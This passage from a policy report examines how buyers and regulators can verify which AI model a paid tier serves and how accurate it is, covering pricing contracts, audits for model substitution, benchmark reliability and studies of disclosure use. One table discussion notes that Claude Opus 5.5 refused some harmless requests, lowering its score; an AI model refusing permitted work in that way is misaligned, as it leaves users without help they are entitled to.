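A buyer who cannot watch the seller can pay according to the quality of the answers. Saig and colleagues tested this with data on 805 prompts and three older OpenAI models. They assumed that an answer better than a reference answer was worth $2 to the buyer. In the best contract they found, the buyer had people compare only the short answers with the reference and paid 47 cents for each one the checkers preferred. The buyer paid 3 cents for each long answer without checking it. Under this contract, the seller earned the most by using the strongest model, and the buyer gained an average of $1.00 per prompt, 14 percent more than under the best contract without selective checking.

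Paying only for success can lead a seller to use a weaker model when customers are free to leave. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) uses public test results in which Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 61 percent of the time at a cost of 27.03 per attempt, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 50 percent of the time at 8.05. A customer who leaves after one success pays the seller once, whichever model does the work. Opus needs 1.64 attempts on average, costing 44.31, while Sonnet needs two, costing 16.10, so the seller prefers Sonnet. A bonus for an unbroken run of successes doesn't work with customers who leave after the first failure, because the seller never collects it.

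Velasevic and colleagues instead tie payment to how much more likely all the results are under the promised model than under the cheap one. This evidence builds up slowly. With these success rates, the results of 100 tasks run on Opus would typically be only about 11 times as likely under Opus as under Sonnet. Grading that many answers is feasible for a large company but not for a subscriber on a $20 plan.

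The right payment also depends on the task. Sreenivas and Larson calculated the share of an answer's value a seller must receive before it switches from a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to the 7-billion-parameter one. Under their assumed costs, the share was 73 percent for mathematics and 31 percent for the broader academic questions. A single price would therefore not give the seller the right incentive for every task a general assistant performs.

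*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) compares two other remedies in a model of expert services. Translated to AI, the setup has four sellers who compete on price and four buyers, each with a question that is equally likely to be easy or hard. A solved question is worth 10 to the buyer. A strong model costs the seller 6 and solves both kinds, while a weak model costs 2 and solves only easy ones.

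- With no rule, theory predicts that sellers always use the weak model and charge for the strong one. Buyers expect this and pay only 3, and total market income is 12.
- With *verifiability*, buyers can see which model the seller used and pay the price for that model. Sellers compete by charging 3 for the weak model and 7 for the strong one. They earn 1 on either, so they have no reason to use the wrong one, and total income rises to 24.
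- With *liability*, the seller must solve the problem. The price settles at 5 for every question, and total income is again 24.

Erlei and Meub then had copies of GPT-5.1 play the buyers and sellers. Under liability, every buyer took part, although most sellers still charged for the expensive service after providing the cheap one. Verifiability helped little, even over 16 rounds, because buyers looked for low prices and ignored what sellers earned from each option. In single-round markets, they bought from sellers who could profit by cheating rather than from those who earned the same margin on either service. Software that shops for AI models might make the same mistake, though these results come from one model in an artificial market.

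An identity notice that outsiders can check is a form of verifiability, but buyers must still judge whether the named model is worth its price. Liability removes that burden, but someone must decide when an answer was wrong, which is much easier for a program that fails its tests than for legal advice. Sellers can also accept liability voluntarily by offering a warranty, and *Three Ceilings* (2026) cites Grossman (1981) among the evidence that this can signal hidden quality. A promise to pay $1 for each wrong answer costs an average of 10 cents per answer if a tenth are wrong and 30 cents if three tenths are, so a weak seller cannot cheaply copy a strong seller's warranty.

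### What a mandated label would do to sellers' effort

A label changes what sellers work on as well as what buyers know. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers who divide their attention among several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. Their main illustration was a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Rewarding one task draws attention away from the others, so the reward should be weaker when the others are harder to measure, and sometimes a fixed wage is best.

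For AI tiers, the theory predicts that developers will improve whatever figure the label shows, partly at the expense of performance it doesn't show. Suppose an assistant makes errors in 10 percent of short questions and 20 percent of long documents, and people use it equally for both. If the law requires a figure only for short questions, the developer might shift its effort until the error rate is 6 percent for short questions and 26 percent for long documents. The label would show 40 percent fewer errors, while the average error rate would rise from 15 to 16 percent. This assumes that the two kinds of work compete for effort. If training that reduces errors on short questions also helps with documents, the same label would lead to improvements in both.

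The prediction also applies to labels that look factual. If sellers had to disclose only the model's name, they could save money by reducing its numerical precision or thinking time, as OpenAI's January change to GPT-5.2 showed. An identity notice should therefore include the settings that affect quality as well as the name.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also argue that restrictions can replace rewards when performance is hard to measure, as when an employer bars salaried staff from doing outside work. A rule against silent downgrades of paid plans, like Article 19 of the EU's Digital Content Directive, similarly restricts what sellers can do without relying on an accuracy score they could optimize for.

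## Tests of which model answered and how accurate it is

A ban on silent downgrades works only if someone can detect violations, and the same is true of rules requiring identity notices or published error rates. Outsiders can now catch many hosts that advertise one open model and deliver another, because anyone can download an open model's weights (the numbers that make it up) and compare its output with the host's. They can do much less to verify the closed models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Outsiders can test accuracy more easily than they can identify a model, but the results depend heavily on what they ask and how.

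### Comparing a service with a trusted copy

A language model's output is partly random, so one odd answer doesn't prove that a different model wrote it. An auditor collects many answers from the service and many from a trusted copy of the named model, then tests whether one model could have produced both sets.

Suppose the named model answers a question "Paris" nine times in ten and "Lyon" otherwise, while a cheaper model says "Paris" seven times in ten and "Lyon" otherwise. Two answers from the named model match 82 percent of the time, two from the cheaper model 58 percent, and one from each 66 percent. A standard measure of the gap between the models, the maximum mean discrepancy, adds the first two figures and subtracts twice the third, which gives 0.82 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.66 = 0.08. It would be zero if both models gave each answer equally often. Small samples can show a gap by chance, so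 the auditor mixes the two sets of answers, splits them again at random and recalculates the gap, repeating this many times. If the real gap is bigger than 95 percent of the shuffled ones, the auditor flags the service. An honest service has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm.

A host can shrink the gap by sending only some requests to the cheaper model. If it sends a fifth of them, customers see "Paris" 86 percent of the time and the measure falls to 0.0032, a twenty-fifth of its former size. The auditor then needs far more answers to distinguish the gap from chance.

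Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested this method and several others on open models, mostly to see whether they could detect a host secretly running a quantized copy. The simplest method was to ask the model what it is. The models usually gave their family name and developer, but they gave their size or precision correctly less than 5 percent of the time. A host can also instruct a model to claim another name.

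Software that recognises models by their writing style did no better. In earlier research, it told different developers' models apart about 98 percent of the time. When distinguishing an original from its quantized copy, it was right about half the time, the rate expected from chance.

Benchmark scores did not distinguish the original Llama 3 70B from its quantized copy either. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the original scored 78.2 percent and the copy 77.8. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the copy scored higher, 33.2 percent to 29.6. With scores this close, buyers probably lose little accuracy from light quantization, so an auditor who can't detect it may be missing little harm. But Cai and colleagues benchmarked only 8-bit copies, and heavier compression can reduce accuracy more.

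Comparing sets of answers worked best on larger models whose host used the quantized copy for every request. When only a fifth of the answers came from the copy, the test flagged the host about 5 percent of the time, no more often than it would flag an honest one. The strongest method compared the probabilities that the model gives to each token, which differ slightly even between an original and its copy. This method requires the host to return those probabilities, and in March 2025 Anthropic, Mistral and Amazon's Bedrock service did not.

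### An audit that allows for honest differences

Honest hosts may run the same model in different ways. One may set a higher temperature, which makes unlikely words more common. Another may discourage repetition, and a third may add its own standing instructions. Each choice changes the answers, so an auditor who compares every host with a single reference copy will accuse some honest ones.

In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) designed an audit for this problem. The auditor sends a few hundred ordinary requests and calculates how improbable each reply would be if the named model had written it. Legitimate settings tend to shift all the replies together, while occasionally substituting another model makes only a few stand out. The auditor therefore finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch, then counts the replies that are still more than three standard deviations too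 improbable. The researchers ran the named model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and set a limit of 5 to 8 such replies in 200, which even the most unusual configuration would seldom exceed.

The researchers collected 143,955 replies from services hosting two open models and from hosts of six other models that a dishonest host might substitute. With 200 requests per audit, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 percent for each of the 26 ordinary services they judged honest. When a simulated host replaced a tenth of its replies with a substitute model's, the audit detected it at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of the 16 combinations of substitute and request type. Each audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took at most about eight minutes of computing on one chip.

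The audit was worst at detecting the previous release of the same model, so a host that keeps serving an old release is harder to catch than one that swaps in a small model. On short replies, the audit caught the older model only 33 or 42 percent of the time when it wrote 10 percent of the replies, depending on who hosted it. On long replies, the audit detected one deployment of that release at most 7 percent of the time, even when that deployment wrote a quarter of the replies.

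The audit can mistake honest practices for cheating. It flagged one host in 79 percent of trials on short replies and 99 percent on long ones because the host adds its own instructions to requests, a practice described in its documentation. Mei and colleagues also had to judge honesty from documents and a brief test of whether each host used the requested temperature, so their 26 hosts could include one that cheats carefully.

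Suppose a regulator audits 100 hosts, five of which replace a tenth of their replies. At a 69 percent detection rate, it would catch three or four of the five. If every honest host had the worst false-alarm rate, the regulator would also falsely accuse six or seven of the other 95. Most honest hosts in the trial had rates well below 1 percent, which would make a false accusation unlikely, but the regulator can't know in advance which hosts have unusual settings. After a failed audit, it should test again and ask for the host's records.

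### What audits of live services have found

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied unofficial resellers, which offer access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini without the developers' regional restrictions. They found 17 of these services, which had been used in 187 academic papers. Between September and December 2025, they tested eight models at each of three popular resellers. They sent chosen questions and compared the replies with a library of known models. Of the 24 offerings, 11 matched a model other than the one advertised. In a trial with known models, the method wrongly flagged 3 percent of honest services. At that rate, error would account for fewer than one of the 11 mismatches on average.

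Two offerings of GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4 9B, a small open model. Two offerings of Gemini 2.0 Flash matched the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash, so not every mismatch was a downgrade. A match is only statistical evidence of which model a host ran. Zhang and colleagues don't extend their findings to the 14 resellers they did not test, and the results are not evidence about the developers' own services.

Their most useful result for a disclosure rule is that all three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the identity test but answered only about 37 percent of a set of medical exam questions correctly, against 83.8 percent for Google's own service. The researchers suspect the resellers had switched off or sharply cut the model's reasoning to save money. A notice that gave only the model's name would have been true in all three cases.

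Hosts that openly sell the same downloadable model differ widely in accuracy too. *You Cannot Pick a Provider from the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured six open models at competing hosts. Eleven hosts of Llama 3.3 70B scored between 40 and 75 percent on one set of maths problems, while nine hosts of the same model all scored 100 percent on an easy classification task. In a larger test, one host came close to the others on general knowledge but failed badly at multi-step reasoning.

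A host's price was almost unrelated to its accuracy, with a typical correlation of +0.05 across models and tasks, though more expensive hosts were reliably faster. Even hosts that advertised the same quantization level could differ sharply in accuracy.

He and colleagues repeated the measurements 13 and 43 days after the first round. Posted prices barely changed, but the best buy (the cheapest available host within five points of the most accurate one) changed in 4 of 17 comparisons in the first interval and 2 of 18 in the second. Some hosts had outages, limited requests or left the market, and a few got worse without announcing it. The researchers sent every request through one intermediary from one place, and they can't tell whether quantization, software or settings caused the gaps. The cause matters less to a buyer than the fact that a test result can go out of date within weeks.

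### Closed models and hidden computation

Outsiders have no trusted copy of a closed model to test against. A reseller's customer can compare its GPT-5 with OpenAI's own service, but nobody outside OpenAI has a trusted copy for checking that service. An auditor could compare answers from a ChatGPT plan with those from the model of the same name that OpenAI sells to developers. A difference would prove little, because ChatGPT runs with OpenAI's own instructions and OpenAI has tuned at least one model for the chat window alone. The auditor could also ask the same questions every week and look for a sudden shift, which would show that something had changed but not what.

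Billing raises a similar problem. Text can break into tokens in more than one way, so a seller could charge for more tokens than the model produced. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) presents a test that caught this after fewer than about 70 answers, with a false-alarm rate below 5 percent. But the auditor needs the model's token probabilities, which only the seller can supply for a closed model. The researchers envisioned a regulator that requires sellers to supply them.

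A seller that counts tokens honestly can still make the model write more than the customer needs. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audited 15 live services and flagged 7 for behaviour consistent with this. Such a service would pass an identity test if the advertised model wrote all of the text.

Special hardware could supply evidence that outside tests can't. Some recent processors, including Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, can run a program in a sealed area that the machine's owner cannot alter and issue a signed record of what they loaded there, a process called attestation. The seller publishes a fingerprint of the model, a short code computed from its weights, and the customer's software checks that the signed record contains the same code. The weights stay secret, so the method suits closed models. Unlike an audit, which covers a sample of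 requests, it can cover every request.

Cai and colleagues tested the sealed mode on a small model running on one chip. The mode cut output by 15 percent when the chip handled a single request and by less than 3 percent when it handled 64 at once, which is closer to how a commercial host works. They did not test a model large enough to need many chips.

With attestation, the customer trusts the chip maker instead of the seller, and the attestation proves only what the record covers. If the record includes the weights but not the reasoning effort, the seller can still lower the effort. Someone must also confirm that the fingerprint belongs to the model described in the system card. For a closed model, only the seller or an inspector with access can do this.

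*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a less demanding arrangement. A trusted auditor gets access to each model once, before launch, and trains a small add-on that gives the model's reasoning summaries, the short accounts of its thinking that some services show beside the answer, a secret statistical preference for certain words. Afterwards the auditor needs only a summary to judge which registered model wrote it. But a seller could use one model to write the summary and another to write the answer, and the auditor's check would cover only the summary.

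### Why one accuracy figure misleads

An accuracy test needs no trusted copy, only questions with known answers. The trouble is that the same assistant can earn very different scores.

One reason is that testers usually ask each question once. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 groups of four close variants, and the researchers asked each question six times. The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try. The researchers then calculated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if asked each of a group's four variants four times. The same five models averaged 85.8 percent.

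The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, failed 2.2 percent of single tries. If those failures had been random, it would have passed all 16 tries at a question about 70 percent of the time. It did so 92.4 percent of the time, because it kept failing the same few questions. Asking Astra again is therefore a poor way to catch its mistakes. Across all 18 models, about half of the lost consistency came from questions that a model missed every time and half from questions it missed only sometimes. Someone with an occasional question cares most about the single-try figure, while a company that runs the same task all day needs the 16-try figure.

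The test also shows how much tiers can differ. The table lists some of its results next to the cheapest personal plan on which each company offers that kind of model. GPT-6 Luna appears under Free because OpenAI said it would move free users to it.

| Model | Cheapest plan | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | ChatGPT Free | 74.8% | 25.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | ChatGPT Plus | 97.3% | 86.9% |
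| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Gemini Plus | 92.5% | 68.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Gemini Pro | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini Ultra | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Free | 91.7% | 67.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Pro | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Max | 93.4% | 73.7% |

On a single try, Luna got about 1 in 4 questions wrong and Sol got about 1 in 37 wrong. But the more expensive model did not always score higher. Neon scored higher than Carbon, which Google keeps for its top plan, and Sonnet scored higher than Opus, largely because Opus refused some harmless requests. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

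These scores come from the highest reasoning effort the researchers tried, which a subscriber may not get. At low effort, Carbon's score for all 16 tries fell from 80.5 to 63.1 percent and Sonnet's from 67.6 to 35.3. Most of Carbon's loss was in maths and rule-following, where it dropped from 97.5 to 55.1 percent. It lost only three points on questions about pictures. A seller that cuts thinking time without telling subscribers could therefore make a model much less accurate on one kind of work and almost no less accurate on another.

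The error rates are higher than people would see in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. They also used a Gemini model to mark answers from competing models. A check with a Claude model suggested that only about 3 percent of the answers marked wrong might have been acceptable.

Wording and language can change a score even more than effort can. Over two weeks in February, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about the day's news, drawn from BBC reports in six languages, for *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. The three best systems answered 94 to 96 percent correctly, and GPT-5 answered 85 percent.

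Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79 percent, compared with 89 to 91 percent in the other languages. The models wrote fluent Hindi but often failed to find the Hindi report and answered from English sources that gave different details. The researchers sent all requests from the United States, which may have steered the searches towards English pages, and the BBC's Hindi service also covers more of the local news that chatbots find hard. Even so, a Hindi speaker who saw only an average across languages would not learn that the product makes about twice as many errors in Hindi as in English.

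Chatbots score higher on multiple-choice questions because they can rule out wrong options. On one day in April, Suzgun and colleagues asked the same questions with and without the options. Accuracy fell from 87 percent to about 71 percent without them, although the ranking of the models stayed the same. In a separate trial, turning off web search lowered the systems' accuracy by 31 to 46 points, so a plan that limits searches may be much less accurate on current events than the model's published score suggests.

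Accuracy fell most on questions that contained a mistake. One asked who the six survivors of an avalanche were, when the article had described the nine people who died. The researchers put 100 such questions to each of four systems and included an answer option for insufficient information. Grok 4 got 70 percent right. GPT-5, which had scored 88 percent on sound questions from the same days, got 19 percent, barely better than guessing. It accepted the false premise 64 percent of the time. This shows a weakness on one kind of question, but 19 percent is a poor estimate of everyday accuracy because real users probably don't misremember the news in every question. The six systems tested were the models of early 2026, and their developers have since released newer ones.

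A score also depends on how the tester counts a refusal to answer. Suppose one assistant answers all 100 questions and gets 90 right. Another answers 85, gets 80 right and says it doesn't know the rest. The first is more accurate by the usual count, 90 percent to 80. But it gave ten wrong answers and the second gave five, which matters more to someone asking about a drug dose. A seller could therefore truthfully advertise either assistant as better.

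Benchmarks also become less useful over time. Developers once used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from open-source projects, as a standard measure of programming ability. In February 2026, OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, which can raise scores without improving skill. Many of the automatic checks that OpenAI examined also rejected correct solutions, which lowers scores unfairly. A law that named this benchmark would have required sellers to keep publishing a score that could be distorted in either direction. To slow this loss of usefulness, Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their questions and kept the other 432 private.

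### How many questions a comparison needs

Suppose a seller advertises that its paid tier scores 98 percent on a 544-question test and its free tier 96 percent. Each score is uncertain, because another 544 questions of the same kind would give a slightly different result. The standard error, which measures that uncertainty, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for a proportion *p* on *n* questions. It is 0.60 percentage points for the paid tier and 0.84 for the free tier. The standard error of the difference is √(0.60² + 0.84²), or 1.03 percentage points.

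The two-point gap is therefore 2/1.03, or about 1.94, standard errors wide. Statisticians usually call a difference significant at the 5 percent level when this ratio, known as *z*, exceeds 1.96, so the gap falls just short. A regulator who applied that rule would have to say that the test had not shown the paid tier to be better, even though the paid tier got half as many questions wrong.

This calculation treats every answer as independent. The 544 questions in the Google test came in groups of similar variants, so they give less information than 544 unrelated questions would, though trying each question six times adds some. The researchers' margins account for both effects and are close to the ones calculated here, at plus or minus 1.5 points for a score of 97.8 percent and 1.7 points for a score of 95.6 percent.

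The totals also leave out which questions each tier missed. Scores of 96 and 98 percent mean about 22 wrong answers for the free tier and 11 for the paid tier. If the free tier missed all 11 questions that the paid tier missed, then it also missed 11 that the paid tier got right, and it got none right that the paid tier missed. Chance would produce a result this one-sided about once in a thousand tests. If the two tiers missed entirely different questions, the evidence is as weak as before. A regulator should therefore ask for the results question by question.

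More questions help, but detecting a small gap takes a great many. If the true scores are 96 and 98 percent, a test with 544 questions per tier would find a significant difference only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80 percent takes about 1,140 questions per tier. The gap between OpenAI's Luna and Sol could be even smaller. One reading of OpenAI's announcement implies that Luna gives 3.8 faulty answers in 100 and Sol 3.2, and a tester would need roughly 14,700 questions per tier to detect that difference. OpenAI could easily run a test that large, but it would be expensive for a consumer group that has to collect reliable answers and have experts mark the replies.

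### Claims that a regulator could check today

The easiest claims to check are numerical limits, such as those on messages and document length. A regulator can buy an ordinary subscription, send messages until the service slows or switches models, and ask about details on different pages of increasingly long documents. It can't check a limit that the seller states only as a multiple of an undisclosed allowance.

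A regulator can also check whether a host is serving the open model it claims to serve, for cents per audit. It would catch most hosts that swap in a smaller model or one from another family. It would miss many that serve the previous release, and it probably wouldn't detect light quantization. To check a reseller of a closed model, it can use the developer's own service as the reference.

When OpenAI, Anthropic or Google sells its own model, the regulator has to look inside the company, where the routing log shows how many of a plan's requests each model answered and at what effort. An agency that can demand documents, such as the FTC, could compare a sample of the logs with the notices customers saw. Attestation could later replace some of these inspections if sellers adopted the hardware and the signed record covered the settings as well as the weights.

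A regulator can check an accuracy claim if the seller states the test, the plan, the effort setting, the language, the date and how it counted refusals. The regulator can then repeat the test through ordinary accounts, preferably with new questions of the same kind, because the seller could recognise the old ones and give them special treatment. With fewer than 100 questions, it could confirm a gap as wide as the 22 points between Luna and Sol on the Google test.

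## Experiments and surveys on how buyers use disclosures

An error rate, even one a regulator has checked, changes a purchase only if the buyer sees it, understands it, believes it and acts on it. Some buyers drop out at each step. If one in five visitors to a plan page notices the error rate, half of those understand it, half of that group believe it, and half of the believers then pick a different plan, the disclosure changes the choices of 2.5 visitors in 100. Researchers have good measurements of how many buyers see disclosures, but little evidence on how many act on them.

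### Who opens the terms

The best-known study of whether buyers open disclosures, *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014), tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 retail shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read no more than a small part of it.

The study tested the informed-minority hypothesis, which is often used to argue against regulating contract terms. It holds that a few careful readers are enough to protect everyone, because a competitive seller that can't tell them apart from other buyers has to offer everyone decent terms. But when only one or two shoppers in 1,000 read the terms, a seller loses almost nothing by ignoring them.

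The hypothesis seems to fit AI better. Researchers found the paragraph about Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard within hours, and Anthropic changed its policy the next day. But the hypothesis assumes that people who read disclosures get the same product as people who don't, and tiers let a company give them different ones. Developers, who read documentation, can choose an exact model, while free users get the one the company assigns. Developers' scrutiny of the models they buy therefore does little for free users.

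Making licence terms more prominent hardly helps buyers. *Will Increased Disclosure Help?* followed 47,399 households to 81 software retailers and found that shoppers were only about 0.36 percent more likely to view licences that sellers disclosed more prominently. Marotta-Wurgler found in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* that people who read a licence were equally likely to buy whether or not its terms favoured the seller.

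Bakos and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle was the effort of reading and understanding the licence terms, since opening them took almost no effort. An error rate is a single number, so it is easier to read than a long legal text. It also describes something the product does every day, whereas most buyers never have the disputes a licence covers. The result is therefore strong evidence against relying on system cards and help articles, but weaker evidence against adding a row for the error rate to the plan table.

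Still, people miss even short facts that they care about. In Zou's survey of American AI users, more than 80 percent were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but about 60 percent did not know whether their own assistant's maker trains models on those conversations.

### A one-page card against a full report

In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) tested whether people make better use of a shorter document. They designed a one-page card, partly inspired by food labels, that lists an AI system's purpose, benefits, risks, data and model accuracy, and compared it with a longer report covering the same content.

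The 235 participants, all in the United States, included a group of 105 members of the public whose makeup matched the census by age, sex and race. Each person wrote two emails arguing for or against using an AI system, one using the card and one using the report. One system recognised shoppers' faces at a supermarket checkout, and the other read number plates in a car park. Two of the researchers marked the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used. Participants also rated each document's usability from 0 to 100.

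| Participants | Email quality, report → card | Time, report → card | Usability, report → card | Preferred the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 AI developers | 2.17 → 3.53 | 7 min 40 s → 6 min 5 s | 59 → 67 | 58% |
| 65 compliance experts | 2.31 → 3.59 | 9 min 55 s → 7 min 24 s | 58 → 69 | 58% |
| 105 members of the public | 1.91 → 2.92 | 6 min 34 s → 5 min 26 s | 49 → 63 | 70% |

Members of the public scored about one point higher on quality, nearly one standard deviation, and finished about a minute sooner. But the gain probably overstates how much a label would help a buyer. The markers gave credit for discussing risks and safeguards, which the card lists side by side, so participants could score well by copying them. They did not judge whether a recommendation was right, and no participant had to choose between two versions of the same product. Some participants also thought the card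 was too simple for a complex decision.

Bogucka and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people who are less comfortable with numbers understand a risk better as "3 out of 10" than as "30%", and absolute rates better than relative ones. OpenAI used a relative rate when it announced that Luna made about 62 percent fewer faulty answers than an older model. On an accuracy label, "four faulty answers in 100" would be easier to understand, and buyers could compare it with another company's figure.

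### Accuracy figures and warnings

People who understand an accuracy figure may still not rely on it. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) asked people to predict the outcomes of speed dates with a model's help. The researchers varied the model's announced accuracy and the accuracy people then observed. Both affected how often people changed their predictions to match the model's, and the effect of the announced figure depended on the accuracy people observed.

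Chatbot users seldom see how accurate the product is as clearly as Yin's participants did. Someone who asks about a tax rule may never learn that the answer was wrong. An announced accuracy figure could therefore influence chatbot users for longer, which would increase both the benefit of an honest figure and the harm from a dishonest one.

Warnings can also work when they concern a particular answer. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine introduced an answer with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and answered more questions correctly, though they still accepted some wrong answers. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

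The experiment gives little support for permanent banners like the one DeepSeek promised the Italian authority. The phrase it tested showed people which answers to doubt, while a permanent banner appears above correct and invented answers alike.

Without a warning, people seem to catch few mistakes. Slashdot's *'Cognitive Surrender' Leads AI Users To Abandon Logical Thinking, Research Finds* (2026) describes experiments with 1,372 people and more than 9,500 trials. Participants accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2 percent of the time and overruled it 19.7 percent. At that rate, a person who gets 100 answers would accept about seven mistakes from an assistant that errs ten times, and about four from one that errs five times.

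People who rarely check answers gain more from a more accurate tier than people who check carefully. They also choose a tier only once, but would have to respond to a warning each time it appears. These are good reasons to publish accuracy where people choose a plan, rather than relying only on warnings beside the answers.

### Where the 90 percent figure comes from

The FTC's claim that users accept AI output without checking it more than 90 percent of the time comes from Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026). Anthropic studied 9,830 conversations on Claude.ai from one week in January 2026, leaving out greetings and small talk. It used an older Claude model to decide which of 11 behaviours each conversation contained. Users checked facts or claims that mattered in 8.7 percent of the conversations, and the FTC's figure is the remaining 91.3 percent.

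That remainder is the share of conversations with no visible check, not the share of answers that people accepted. Some conversations may have contained no important facts to check, and the data do not show when users recognised a mistake from their own knowledge. Anthropic counted other kinds of scrutiny separately and found that users questioned Claude's reasoning in 15.8 percent of conversations and noticed that it might lack context in 20.3 percent.

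The figure is also a share of conversations, not of users. If users checked facts in a random 8.7 percent of their conversations, a user with ten conversations would have a 60 percent chance of checking at least once.

Anthropic's *How people check Claude's work*, published in September, covers some of what the index could not measure. Of 129 people interviewed, 51 percent described checking Claude's work against something outside the conversation, such as a source document, a test or another person. The interviewees had registered for a course on using AI well, and most of those who answered the survey questions used AI daily, so they probably check more than most people do. Anthropic does not generalise the results to other users.

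National Law Review's *Nearly 80% of Americans Make Decisions Based on AI* reports a survey of the American public in which 17.4 percent of AI users said they always verify what AI tells them, and about 12 percent said they rarely or never do. People probably overstate how often they check. Even so, most seem to check only some answers, which contradicts the FTC's claim but supports its broader point that many people rely on AI without checking.

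Sixty-two of Anthropic's interviewees named an obstacle to checking answers, most often a lack of expertise in the subject. The researchers had expected lack of time to be the most common. An error rate for a specific subject, such as law or medicine, would therefore be most useful to people who can't judge the answers themselves and are least able to estimate the rate from experience.

### What people pay for

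In a choice experiment, Zou asked each participant to make six choices, each between two invented AI plans or neither. The plans differed in monthly price, whether people at the company review conversations, whether the company trains its models on them, and whether answers contain sponsored content. Price was the main reason for 38 percent of the choices. Zou estimated that people would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers out of their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to keep their conversations out of training.

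The plans did not differ in accuracy, so the experiment can't show what buyers would pay for fewer errors. It does show that stated preferences can differ widely from purchases. Only 18 percent of the participants had ever paid for a plan with better privacy protection.

Zou also found that people who knew whether their assistant's maker trains on their conversations used 0.34 more privacy tools, out of five, than similar people who did not know. Each extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with only 0.17 more tools. This is encouraging for disclosure, but people who already want to protect themselves may be more likely to look up the policy.

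In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed people about why they chose their AI assistants. The survey drew 388 responses in late 2025. Most came from technology forums and only 180 people finished it, so it represents enthusiasts better than the public. ChatGPT users rated its interface highest among their reasons, at 4.06 out of 5. Claude users rated suitability for work tasks 3.84 and answer quality 3.80, and DeepSeek users rated word of mouth 4.02.

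When Awan and colleagues asked users about their frustrations, 38 of 170 answers mentioned hallucination, more than any other problem, while 15 mentioned usage limits. Many of these users would presumably want to see an error rate. They could easily act on it, since 82 percent had used at least two assistants in the past six months.

ChatGPT's free users rated their satisfaction 3.72 out of 5 and its paying users 3.87, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The paid models may be little better at everyday tasks, or users may not notice the errors those models avoid. People may also choose the tier that suits them, in which case similar satisfaction would show that the tiers work well.

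Satisfaction is a poor substitute for a measured error rate. People whose first assistant was ChatGPT rated it 4.16, while people who came to it from another assistant rated it 2.82.

### Stated choices and real purchases

Participants in experiments read documents because the researchers pay them to. Bogucka and colleagues paid about $12 an hour and included questions to catch inattentive participants. Almost no shoppers in the study by Bakos and colleagues got as far as reading anything, so a laboratory result describes only the small share of buyers who would.

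Participants also spend imaginary money. Zou's dollar values count only choices in which people picked one of the two plans, so they leave out people who would rather pay nothing. In practice, people can be less responsive even when the better option is free. Fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's free users used a reasoning model on a given day before OpenAI's router began choosing it for them.

Employers choose the plan for many workers, so surveys of individuals provide little evidence about those purchases. Experiments with a fixed label also do not show how sellers would respond, for example by improving the disclosed figure while making something else worse.

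A company could learn much about how buyers use accuracy disclosures by running a trial on its own plan page. It would show an error rate for each tier to a random half of visitors, then compare which plans the two halves bought and how many people later cancelled. If 5 percent of visitors normally subscribe and showing the error rates raised that to 5.5 percent, the company would need about 31,000 visitors in each half to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. ChatGPT's plan page should attract that many quickly. The company has little reason to publish a result that favours mandatory disclosure, so a regulator might have to require the trial or take part in it.

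### When software does the buying

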